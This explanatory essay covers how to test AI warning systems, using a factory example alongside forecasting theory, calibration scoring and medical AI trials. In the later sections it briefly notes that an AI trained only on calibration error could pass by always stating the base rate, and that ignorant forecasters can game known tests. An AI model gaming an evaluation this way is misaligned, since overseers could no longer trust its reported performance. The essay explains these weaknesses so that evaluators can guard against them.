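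Following accounts over time is harder because people who lose tend to stop trading. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, examined 588 million Polymarket trades and found that performance persisted modestly from month to month, but it warns that this may reflect which accounts remained in the sample. Similarly, a vendor could make its systems look more consistent by quietly withdrawing the ones that fail. The factory manager should therefore keep a system in the count after its vendor switches it off.

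Persistent success also doesn't show whether someone has foresight or privileged information. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* points out that skill in basketball markets may mean reading injury news quickly, while in geopolitical markets it may sometimes mean access to state secrets. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the success of the largest winners.

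## What does a calibration check show, and can an ignorant system pass it?

Forecasters on sites like Metaculus give probabilities, which allow a check that a count of hits does not. The tester takes every event to which a forecaster gave a 30 percent chance, sees whether about 30 percent of them happened, and does the same for every other probability the forecaster used. If the stated probabilities match the frequencies, the forecaster is *calibrated*.

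Some experts fail this check badly. The survey *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65 percent chance to good outcomes that happened 15 percent of the time, and pessimists gave a 70 percent chance to bad outcomes that happened 12 percent of the time.

The factory's manager can't run this check on "Do not run machine 7 this week", because the message gives no probability.

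### Putting a number on a bare warning

If the AI system can answer questions, the manager can ask how likely the failure is. Scoring the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If the forecaster believes the chance is p but states q, the average penalty they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

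which is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. The system's answer may still have little to do with whatever led it to send the warning.

Many systems calculate an internal score and send a warning when it passes a threshold, so the developer may be able to supply that score. The score isn't necessarily a probability, even if it runs from 0 to 100 like the Epic Sepsis Model's.

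The manager can also ignore the system's own numbers and estimate the chance of failure from how often failures followed warnings, or the absence of one, in the past. Going by last year's record, that chance would be 30 percent after a warning and 4.5 percent without one.

These labels fit last year's data perfectly because they were calculated from it, so only new cases can test them. Another 20 warnings would be a weak test. If each warning has a 30 percent chance of coming true, the system will get between 2 and 10 hits about 97 or 98 percent of the time. A guesser with a 5 percent success rate would also land in that range about a quarter of the time.

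### Why "always 5 percent" is perfectly calibrated

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where rainy and dry days alternate. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain before every rainy day and 0 percent before every dry one. Another says 50 percent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score distinguishes them, with 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

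It can do so because it has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The *calibration error* is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event followed it. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, so it measures how well the forecaster separates dangerous cases from safe ones. *Uncertainty* is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, and no forecaster can change it. (Foster and Hart combine the last two parts into one, which they call refinement.)

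For the factory's AI system, the resolution is

0.02 × (0.30 − 0.05)² + 0.98 × (0.045 − 0.05)² = 0.0013

where 0.02 and 0.98 are the shares of machine-weeks with and without a warning. The table compares it with other forecasts for the same factory.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| AI system: 30% when warned, 4.5% otherwise | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.0475 | 0.0462 |
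| Minor-fault rule: 20% just after a fault, 3.3% otherwise | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0450 |
| AI system next year, if only 1 of 20 warnings is a hit | 0.0013 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0488 |

The AI system's Brier score is only 2.7 percent better than that of someone who always says 5 percent, even though failures followed its warnings at six times the base rate, because it missed most of the failures. Its squared errors over the 1,000 machine-weeks add up to 46.2, and 40.1 of that comes from the 44 failures it gave no warning of. Even if the system had sent only its six correct warnings, with a 100 percent chance on each, its Brier score would have been 0.0421, about 11 percent better than always saying 5 percent.

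The last row shows what to expect if last year's six hits were luck. The factory again has 50 failures, but only one follows a warning, and the manager still reads each warning as a 30 percent chance of failure. The forecasts are then worse than always forecasting 5 percent, by the same margin as they seemed better the year before.

Foster and Hart's remedy for wrong labels is to keep updating them. Each time the forecaster gives a number, the user replaces it with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. If it has rained on 40 percent of the days when the forecaster said 70 percent, the user reads the next "70 percent" as 40 percent. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the forecaster's entire calibration error, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. But if the forecaster says 50 percent every day, updating the number can't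 show which days will be wet.

Calibration matters to anyone who acts on the numbers. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that if forecasts are calibrated, a person who takes each number at face value and makes the best decision on that basis could not have done better in the long run by responding to any number differently, whatever their costs. In the factory, where it pays to stop a machine if its chance of failure is above 10 percent, the manager needs to trust that machines given a 30 percent chance of failure don't fail only 5 percent of the time.

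The same paper shows that ranking forecasters by resolution is less dependable than checking whether they are calibrated. A forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier score is also calibrated by every other proper score whose penalties have an upper limit. But Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by a different proper score. When two systems are close, the manager should therefore use a score that reflects the decision at hand.

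### Yellow, orange and red warnings

Weather services often issue warnings in levels instead of probabilities. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) describe a way to score such warnings and illustrate it with an imaginary town on a river. The townspeople decide how bad it would be to miss each kind of flood compared with a false alarm, and these judgements determine when to warn.

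| Warning | River height | Effect | A miss is as bad as | Warn if the chance is at least | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow | Over 3 m | Causeway floods | 1 false alarm | 50% | 1 |
| Orange | Over 4 m | Primary school closes | 3 false alarms | 25% | 3 |
| Red | Over 6 m | A third of the town is cut off | 4 false alarms | 20% | 10 |

At each level, the penalty for a false alarm is the weight, which reflects how much is at stake, times the probability in the fifth column. The penalty for a miss is the weight times one minus that probability. If the service expects the river to pass 6 metres and it doesn't, the penalty is 10 × 0.2 = 2. If the river passes 6 metres when the service didn't expect it to, the penalty is 10 × 0.8 = 8.

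Under these penalties, forecasters do best by following the instructions. If a forecaster thinks the chance of a 6-metre flood is p, the expected penalty before the weight is applied is 0.2 × (1 − p) for warning and 0.8 × p for not warning. The two are equal when p is 20 percent, so warning is the better choice only above that.

Common performance targets can reward much stranger behaviour. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, give the example of Australia's fire weather warnings, which had to detect at least 70 percent of events with no more than 40 percent false alarms. Late in the year, a region well above the 70 percent target but over the false alarm limit would have the best chance of meeting both if it warned only when dangerous fire weather was nearly certain.

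For the factory, the 10 percent threshold gives a penalty of 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.9 for a miss. The AI system's total penalty is 14 × 0.1 + 44 × 0.9 = 41, compared with 45 for never warning. Each point is worth $200,000 at the factory's costs, so the 4-point difference is the same $800,000 saving as before. The minor-fault rule's penalty is lower still, at 35.

The method also works for words like "low", "medium" and "high", if the forecaster has said which probabilities they stand for. Taggart and colleagues use the chance of lightning as an example, with boundaries at 33 and 67 percent. If both boundaries have a weight of 1, "low" gets a penalty of 0 when there is no lightning and 1 when there is. "Medium" gets a penalty of 0.33 either way, so a forecaster who always hedges gets a moderate penalty every time.

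Counting misses and false alarms separately can reveal differences that an average score hides. Taggart and colleagues scored two years of warnings for heavy rain at 110 places in New South Wales. The official forecasts, which meteorologists had edited, and fully automatic ones had almost the same average penalty, but most of the automatic system's penalty came from misses, while about half of the official forecasts' penalty came from false alarms. The official forecasts tended to overstate the chance of heavy rain, and they would have scored 7 percent better if the service had warned at a stated chance of 34 percent instead of 25. The 34 percent threshold was the one that scored best on those same two years, so the gain in later years might be smaller.

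Warning levels can also hide danger if the categories are badly defined. Taggart and Wilke imagine a service that issues a yellow warning when any single category of rain has at least a 10 percent chance. The service would warn of an 11 percent chance of moderate rain with no chance of anything worse, but not of a 9 percent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, which adds up to a 27 percent chance of at least moderate rain. They recommend categories such as "moderate or worse", which prevent this.

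### Passing without knowing anything

Someone who always says 5 percent has to know the base rate to be calibrated, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even the base rate.

Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain, and then it either rains or doesn't. The theorem assumes nothing about the weather. It holds even if an opponent, called Nature in this literature, knows the forecaster's method and every past forecast and chooses the weather to spoil the forecaster's record.

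If the forecasting method is deterministic, an opponent who controls the weather can make it fail the calibration check. The opponent works out each forecast in advance, then makes it rain if the forecast is below 50 percent and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster picks partly at random, and the opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the pick, the calibration error shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does.

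Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a simple version in which the forecaster says only "25 percent" or "75 percent". The first is acceptable if it rains on at most half the days when the forecaster uses it, and the second if it rains on at least half. The forecaster keeps two running totals:

excess = rainy days after "25 percent" − half of all days with that forecast

shortfall = half of all days with "75 percent" − rainy days after that forecast

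If the shortfall is zero or less, the forecaster says "75 percent". Otherwise, if the excess is zero or less, the forecaster says "25 percent". When both are above zero, the forecaster chooses at random, saying "25 percent" with probability

shortfall / (shortfall + excess)

Suppose the excess is 3 and the shortfall is 1. The forecaster then says "25 percent" with probability 1/4 and "75 percent" with probability 3/4. If it rains, the excess goes up by 0.125 on average and the shortfall goes down by 0.375. Multiplying each change by its total gives 3 × 0.125 − 1 × 0.375 = 0. If it stays dry, both changes reverse and the result is still zero. No pattern of weather can therefore systematically push the totals upwards. They still vary by chance, but after 10,000 days they will typically be no more than about 50, or half a percent of the days.

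The same idea works with finer forecasts, such as whole percentages. Foster and Vohra's survey gives a general proof in three steps.

1. Treat a fixed number of days as a game in which the forecaster loses by the amount of the calibration error and Nature wins the same amount.
2. Imagine that Nature has to reveal its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then work out the true chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest allowed number. Over enough days, the frequencies will match.
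3. Apply the minimax theorem from game theory. In a finite game of this kind, a player who may randomise can do as well without seeing the opponent's plan as with it. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that keeps the calibration error low against every plan.

This proves that a strategy exists but doesn't provide one, so explicit rules like Pomatto's are useful. Calibration also takes many forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the error of such random strategies generally falls with the square root of the number of forecasts, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

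### Stricter tests have the same weakness

A tester might catch the ignorant forecaster by also checking calibration on subsets of days. Suppose the weather repeats a cycle of two wet days and two dry days. Someone who says 50 percent every day is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. But it rains on every day that follows two dry days, so checking those days separately exposes the forecaster.

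Adding more checks like this doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra's survey reports that an ignorant forecaster can eventually satisfy, all at once, every check a computer program could carry out.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result beyond calibration. If a test gives a verdict after a limited time and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it almost as reliably, whatever happens. The proof is much the same, because the second step only requires that the forecaster can pass once Nature has revealed its plan. Shmaya later removed the time limit for practically any test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes.

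Keeping the test secret doesn't necessarily stop an ignorant forecaster from passing it. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests and prepare for the mixture. This assumes the forecaster has a good idea of which tests are possible and how likely each one is.

### Asking for the whole theory

A forecaster who gives one probability a day never has to say what they would have forecast if things had gone differently. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show that a tester who instead has the forecaster's entire theory in advance, including statements like "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after", can use tests that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. Dekel and Feinberg (2005) constructed the first such test in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*.

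Pomatto explains a simple test with white and black swans, and the same test applies to quiet weeks and machine failures. For each theory, the tester finds the smallest number of quiet weeks for which the theory gives less than a 5 percent chance that the machine will last that long and then fail. If the theory gives a 5 percent chance of failure every week, the number is 59, so the tester rejects the theory if the machine runs for at least 59 weeks before its first failure.

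An ignorant expert can choose at random from a list of theories, but each theory is refuted if the first failure comes after a certain number of quiet weeks. If the highest of these limits is 500 weeks, a first failure after 500 quiet weeks refutes every theory on the list. Adding a theory with a higher limit doesn't help, because a first failure after an even longer quiet spell would refute that one too.

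This safeguard is rather weak. If the machine fails in week 10, every theory with a limit above 10 passes, however foolish. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) also prove in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that an ignorant expert can delay rejection for any number of periods chosen in advance, if the expert may propose any theory and the test rarely rejects a true one. The test might therefore not reject the expert while the factory still exists.

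An AI system is easier to examine this way than a human expert. The tester can run a fixed version of the software on invented histories and record what it forecasts for each, but only if the vendor provides the software and not just a weekly message.

Some tests escape Sandroni's result because an ignorant forecaster would need too much computation to pass them. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a quick test in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. To pass, an ignorant forecaster would have to factor the number, which is very hard, and give a high probability to the correct factors. This shows that the tester can have an advantage, but predicting machine failures doesn't involve arithmetic problems of this kind.

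Testers can also accept a calibration test that fails true experts in a small set of possible worlds. *Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) constructs one that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing.

### Setting two forecasters against each other

Feinberg and Stewart (2008) found a more practical solution, *cross-calibration*, in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*. Suppose one economist often gives a 40 percent chance of rising unemployment in months when another gives 30 percent. Unemployment can't rise in both 40 and 30 percent of those months, so at least one of the economists must be wrong. The tester groups the months by the pair of forecasts and checks each forecaster within each group.

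A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass this test in the long run, whatever the other forecasters do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside one who knows these probabilities will fail, except in a small set of possible worlds where the ignorant forecaster's predictions happen to be close to correct.

The factory already has two forecasters, the AI system and the minor-fault rule. If all 20 warnings followed minor faults, the groups look like this:

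| AI system's forecast | Minor-fault rule's forecast | Machine-weeks | Failures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 20% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 4.5% | 20% | 80 | 14 | 17.5% |
| 4.5% | 3.3% | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |

Judged on its own, the AI system was perfectly calibrated, but comparing it with the simple rule reveals an obvious flaw. In 80 machine-weeks, the rule called for caution because a minor fault had just occurred, but the AI system gave no warning. Its silence was supposed to mean a 4.5 percent chance of failure, so we would expect three or four failures in those weeks. There were 14, far too many to put down to luck. A manager who took the silence as reassurance would have badly underestimated the risk.

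The first row favours the AI system, because failures followed 30 percent of its warnings and the rule gave only 20 percent. But, as before, 20 warnings are too few to confirm a difference that small.

Cross-calibration works best when one of the forecasters knows the truth. Later work by Olszewski and Sandroni, cited in Foster and Vohra's survey, shows that if none of them knows it, they can all pass a test designed to identify an informed forecaster. Feinberg and Stewart propose a stricter version that two ignorant forecasters can almost never pass together, but it also fails some true experts.

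### A system that was never built to pass

The theorem describes someone who is trying to pass a known test, sees every outcome and adjusts later forecasts to make up for earlier errors. Nothing suggests that the factory's AI system does this. Its messages contained no probabilities, and the manager added the 30 and 4.5 percent afterwards. If those percentages still match the results next year, that will show the success rates were stable, but even a worthless system can have a stable success rate.

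An ordinary vendor can look calibrated much more easily by giving the base rate every time, which takes no random choices or knowledge of game theory. An AI system could also learn to do this without anyone intending to cheat. If the developer trains it only to reduce its calibration error, it can succeed by giving the base rate, say 5 percent, for every machine. The bets against inflation forecasts described earlier were also calibration checks, so winning them would not have shown that a model could tell a bad month from a good one.

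Requiring resolution is the best defence against both the ignorant strategist and the harmless base-rate forecaster, which is why Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score. No strategy can guarantee a good Brier score whatever the weather does. For example, if a fair coin toss decides whether it rains, no forecaster can average better than 0.25 in the long run.

That also means the score needs a comparison. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best possible for coin tosses but terrible for weather that alternates every day. Foster and Vohra's survey makes the same point about proper scores in general: they are good for comparing two forecasters but can't show by themselves whether a single forecaster knows the truth. In the factory, the score should be compared with the minor-fault rule's 0.0450, using new cases and probabilities that were all fixed beforehand.

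Sandroni's result doesn't apply to this comparison, because it covers only tests that everyone who knows the true probabilities will pass. Such a person will sometimes fail a test that requires beating a baseline rule. If every machine had the same 5 percent chance of failing each week, an honest expert would forecast 5 percent for each one and would not beat the rule "always 5 percent". The manager can accept that unfairness, since an expert who can't improve on the base rate can't help decide which machine to stop.

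## What if people act on the warnings?

Suppose that after the trial the manager starts passing each message to the foreman, who stops the named machine for the week. This prevents 80 percent of the failures that would otherwise have happened, since a machine can still fail while someone is shutting it down or testing it. If the AI system is as good as last year's record suggests, 30 percent of the machines it names would have failed had they kept running. But the new record will show a success rate of only

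true risk × (1 − share of failures prevented) = 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 percent

Twenty warnings would then produce one hit instead of six. Someone guessing at random would also get about one, given the 5 percent base rate. An auditor who saw only this record would think the system was worthless, even though its warnings were helping to prevent nearly five failures a year.

The auditor can't work out the true risk from the 6 percent without knowing what share of failures the stoppages prevent. The true risk could be 30 percent if they prevent 80 percent of failures, 12 percent if they prevent half, or 6 percent if they prevent none. The vendor could make matters worse by retraining the system on the new records. In those records, the vibration that used to come before a failure is usually followed by a week without one, so the next version may learn to ignore the vibration.

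### Predictions that cause the harm

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If doctors believe that a patient will die whatever they do, they may hold back treatment, and the patient may die for lack of it. Doctors do use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, to avoid giving burdensome treatment to patients with a poor outlook.

A harmful self-fulfilling prediction can look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital. The hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing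 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients the treatment was helping.

This example uses invented numbers to show what happens to the model's AUROC. Here, AUROC measures how often the model ranks a survivor above a patient who died, with ties counted as half.

| | Survivors per 100, slow-growing tumours | Survivors per 100, fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
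| Before the model: everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| After: only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die, yet the model appears to have improved. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in this way even when the treatment's effect was not extreme.

A helpful model can look worse when doctors act on its warnings. If they start treating the patients it marks as high-risk, and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUROC falls. Interpreting a change in AUROC therefore requires knowing how doctors treated patients before and how they use the model now.

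| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The factory belongs in the last row because nobody stopped machines before the warnings began. The table holds only if there are two kinds of patient, their proportions haven't changed, and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using it to work out afterwards whether a model did harm, but not as a substitute for a proper trial.

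Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model was calibrated before doctors used it and stays calibrated afterwards, it has not helped anyone. Either the doctors treat patients as they did before, or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference. In the factory, if 30 percent of the named machines still failed after the foreman began stopping them, the stoppages would be achieving nothing. Yet van Amsterdam and colleagues find that American and European drug regulators' guidance on medical AI concentrates on monitoring predictive performance, which would not expose the problem with the radiotherapy model.

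### Looking harder where the warning points

Some harms are recorded only if someone looks for them. If the foreman has mechanics take machine 7 apart after a warning, they may find a cracked guard that nobody would have noticed for months. If the manager counts the crack as a dangerous failure, the warning becomes a hit. Machine 8 may have the same crack but stay in the "quiet" column because nobody inspected it.

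Something similar happened in a trial at 45 American primary care sites, where an AI system examined electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, for signs that the heart was pumping weakly. An ultrasound scan can confirm this. According to Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 19.5 percent of flagged patients received a new diagnosis when their doctors saw the AI's result, compared with 14.5 percent when they didn't. Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, show that the extra diagnoses came from more scanning. Doctors who saw the result scanned 49.6 percent of flagged patients, and the others scanned 38.1 percent, but a scan was about equally likely to find a weak heart in either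 group.

Finding those patients may well have helped them. But it doesn't mean the AI system predicted better when doctors could see its output, because the weak hearts were there all along. To measure its success rate fairly, researchers would have to scan flagged patients equally often in both groups, and scan some of the patients it didn't flag. They could avoid the problem by counting an outcome that nobody has to search for, such as death.

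### Withholding half the warnings

The sealed file in the factory's first year was a silent trial, like the one of sepsis scores in Massachusetts hospitals, so it measured predictive accuracy without these distortions. A silent trial doesn't show whether acting on the warnings would help. It can also underrate a system that detects the same trouble as the staff, because the staff will have stopped some of those machines before they could fail.

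Randomly withholding some of the warnings answers both questions. Each time the system issues a warning, the software has an equal chance of sending it to the foreman or only recording it in the log. The software doesn't tell the foreman when it withholds a warning, because that would itself be a warning. Suppose 100 warnings split evenly, with these results.

| | Warnings | Failures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
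| Withheld | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Shown to the foreman | 50 | 3 | 6% |

The withheld warnings test whether the system can predict failures. Picking machines at random, with a 5 percent base rate, would yield 2.5 failures on average, and 15 or more about once in 80 million tries. But a guesser who picked only machines with a recent minor fault would get 15 or more about 6 percent of the time, so these warnings would not quite settle whether the system predicts better than that simple rule.

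Comparing the two rows shows whether acting on the warnings helped. The coin made the two groups alike on average, so the foreman's response is the most likely reason that only 3 machines failed after shown warnings, compared with 15 after withheld ones. If the response made no difference, a gap this large in favour of the shown warnings would occur by chance about 1 time in 600. The reduction is 80 percent, but with so few failures the true figure could be anywhere from about 35 to 94 percent. The 50 stoppages and 3 failures after shown warnings cost the factory $1.6 million, while the 15 failures after withheld warnings cost $3 million.

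The comparison alone can't show that the system can predict failures, because stopping any machine makes it less likely to fail. If the system had named machines at random, about 2.5 failures would have followed the withheld warnings and 0.5 the shown ones, which is also an 80 percent reduction.

Comparing the warnings people heeded with those they ignored is less reliable than choosing at random which to act on, because the two groups may differ in other ways. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) makes such a comparison for 2,906 hospital patients who triggered an alert. Cardiac arrests were about half as common among patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours as among the rest (1.06 against 2.07 percent). But staff may have responded more readily to patients they thought they could save. A patient whose heart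 stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, would also be counted in the group without a response, even if staff were on their way. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the patients, but random choice would also have balanced the unknown ones.

### A text message about a dying patient

The best test of an unexplained warning comes from Taiwan. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomly assigned 15,965 patients of 39 doctors to ordinary care or to care with alerts from an AI system. The system scored each patient's risk from their ECG and flagged those who scored higher than 95 percent of an earlier population.

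When a patient in the alert group was flagged, the doctor immediately received a text message with the words "An ECG indicates a high risk of mortality" and a request to attend to the patient intensively (Iapoce, 2024, *AI-Enabled Electrocardiogram Alert Intervention Reduces All-Cause Mortality*). The message named no disease and recommended no treatment, but it linked to the ECG and the AI system's prediction. *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023) reports that Chin Lin, one of the trial's leaders, said the researchers didn't know what doctors should do after such an alert, so they asked doctors to take it seriously and decide for themselves.

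The system also ran on the ECGs of patients in ordinary care, but *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* reports that doctors saw those results only after the trial. We can therefore compare flagged patients in both groups, using figures from an earlier summary by Lin, Lin and Liu in *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*.

| | Alerts shown | Alerts withheld |
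| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 8,001 | 7,964 |
| Died within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Flagged patients | 709 | 688 |
| Flagged patients who died within 90 days | 16.0% | 23.0% |
| Flagged patients who died of heart problems | 0.2% | 2.4% |

The right-hand column shows that the warnings were predictive. Of the flagged patients whose doctors received no alert, 23 percent died, more than five times the rate for the whole group. The system flagged fewer than one patient in 11, but those patients accounted for nearly half the deaths.

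The difference between the columns shows that the alerts prevented about seven deaths per 100 flagged patients, or one for every 14 alerts. Allowing for when the deaths occurred, the alerts lowered flagged patients' risk of death by 31 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 47 percent). They lowered the risk for all patients by 17 percent (1 to 30 percent), so the trial only just ruled out no effect overall. Deaths among unflagged patients were about equally common in both groups, which suggests that doctors weren't falsely reassured when the system rated a patient low-risk.

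Nobody knows exactly how the alerts saved lives. Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care, more heart scans, more blood tests for salts such as potassium, and more treatment for irregular heartbeats. Yet only about two of the seven deaths prevented per 100 flagged patients were heart deaths. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Topol notes that these patients died of many causes and calls the unknown mechanism the trial's main limitation.

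Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who wasn't involved in the trial, told Merschel that the patients may have done better because doctors spent more time on them and did more tests, rather than because of the predictions. The alerts probably did work through extra attention, but the predictions still mattered. Only about four in 100 patients in ordinary care died, so even perfect care for patients picked at random could not have prevented seven deaths per 100. The system must have been directing attention to people in unusual danger. It is less clear whether this required AI, because the system's scores tended to rise with age and heart rate, and the trial had no third group in which a simple rule using such measurements sent the same message.

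So people can benefit from a warning without knowing the reason for it, at least if they can investigate for themselves. Lin thinks the alerts helped most when a patient didn't look very ill, because doctors would have given obviously ill patients intensive care anyway. But this is one trial in one country, and many of the researchers could profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the software. Taj and colleagues, who searched for studies up to May 2026, included no other randomised trial designed mainly to measure deaths.

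A later trial at a Taiwanese hospital tested ECG alerts for weak hearts in 13,631 inpatients whose doctors weren't heart specialists. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13.0 percent of flagged patients received a new diagnosis when doctors saw the alert, compared with 8.9 percent when they didn't. Doctors who saw alerts consulted heart specialists more often but, unlike in the American trial, didn't do more scans. Their scans of flagged patients found a weak heart 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent without alerts. Death rates within 30 days were about the same (4.3 percent with alerts and 4.5 percent without), but the trial was designed to count diagnoses, and a month is a short time for treatment of a weak heart to save lives.

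Both Taiwanese trials randomised patients rather than doctors, so the same doctor could have patients in both groups. A habit learned from the alerts could then have improved care for the comparison patients too, making the alerts look less useful than they are. Randomising whole wards or hospitals avoids this problem but needs many more patients.

### Sepsis deaths before and after

Most hospitals that switch on an AI system compare results before and after, rather than randomizing. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) is one such study, of Epic's sepsis model in one health system. Clinicians first saw the model's output on 21 August 2024. The researchers trained other models on the 86,884 hospital stays before that date, then used them to estimate what would have happened in the 14,254 stays from that date until 26 December if clinicians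 hadn't seen the output.

The researchers found that 1.21 percent of patients died, against an expected 1.82 percent. Antibiotic use was also lower, at 43.5 percent instead of 47.0 percent, so the improvement didn't come from giving everybody antibiotics. They concluded that the model was safe and effective.

The drop in deaths looks too large for the model to have caused all of it. About 87 fewer patients died than the 259 or so expected, a reduction of a third. Sepsis contributes to about a third of American hospital deaths, so if this health system is typical, the model would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis. Wong and colleagues report that only a small share of the current version's alerts are correct, which makes this even less likely.

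The two periods also differ in other ways. The earlier one includes a whole winter, while the later one ends in December. The study averaged about 195 stays a day before the change and 111 after it, so it may not have covered the same mix of patients throughout. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences that appear in the records, but not for a new infection policy or better staffing that began the same autumn.

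A control group can rule out some of these explanations. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes a study by Verma and colleagues in which deaths appeared to fall after a hospital introduced an AI tool. When the researchers compared this fall with the change in a control group over the same period, the estimate became too imprecise to show that the tool had any effect.

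An organisation with several sites can introduce the warnings at different times and compare sites that have them with those still waiting. Taj and colleagues describe the rollout of an alert for deteriorating patients at 19 American hospitals. Patients who triggered it were 16 percent less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals already using it than at hospitals that had not yet started. The order wasn't random, though, and well-run hospitals may have been ready first. A *stepped-wedge* trial randomises the order in which sites start. Every site eventually gets the warnings, which makes staff more willing to take part. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for such a trial in South Korea.

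Sepsis alerts have also been tested in a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients. Those whose alerts went to doctors and pharmacists received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. The system was probably Epic's, judging by ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The trial is evidence that such alerts can help, but it is much too small to confirm that they cut hospital deaths by a third.

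### When is it right to withhold a warning?

If the Taiwanese alerts work as well as the trial suggests, showing them to doctors for the 688 flagged patients in ordinary care would have prevented about 48 deaths. That is uncomfortable, but nobody could have known it beforehand. Lin told Merschel that researchers already knew AI could predict death from an ECG, but not whether telling doctors would make any difference. The alerts might have led to risky, unnecessary treatment or drawn doctors away from patients who needed them more. Patients in ordinary care also still received all their usual care.

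Withholding warnings is easiest to defend while people who know the evidence can't tell whether the warnings do more good than harm. Most of a new system's warnings may be noise, so a silent trial is the natural start. If that trial shows that the system can predict events, but nobody knows whether acting on its warnings helps, it is reasonable to withhold warnings at random. Once a good trial has shown a benefit, it is hard to justify withholding the same warnings from similar people just to estimate the benefit more precisely. The Taiwanese ECG system, for example, went into use in 14 military hospitals.

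This order doesn't suit every warning. If a message said that gas was leaking beside machine 7, the manager should send someone to check at once, whatever the system's record, because checking takes little effort and an explosion could kill people. Withholding a warning is easier to justify when acting on it is expensive or risky in itself, such as stopping work for a week or giving someone a strong drug.

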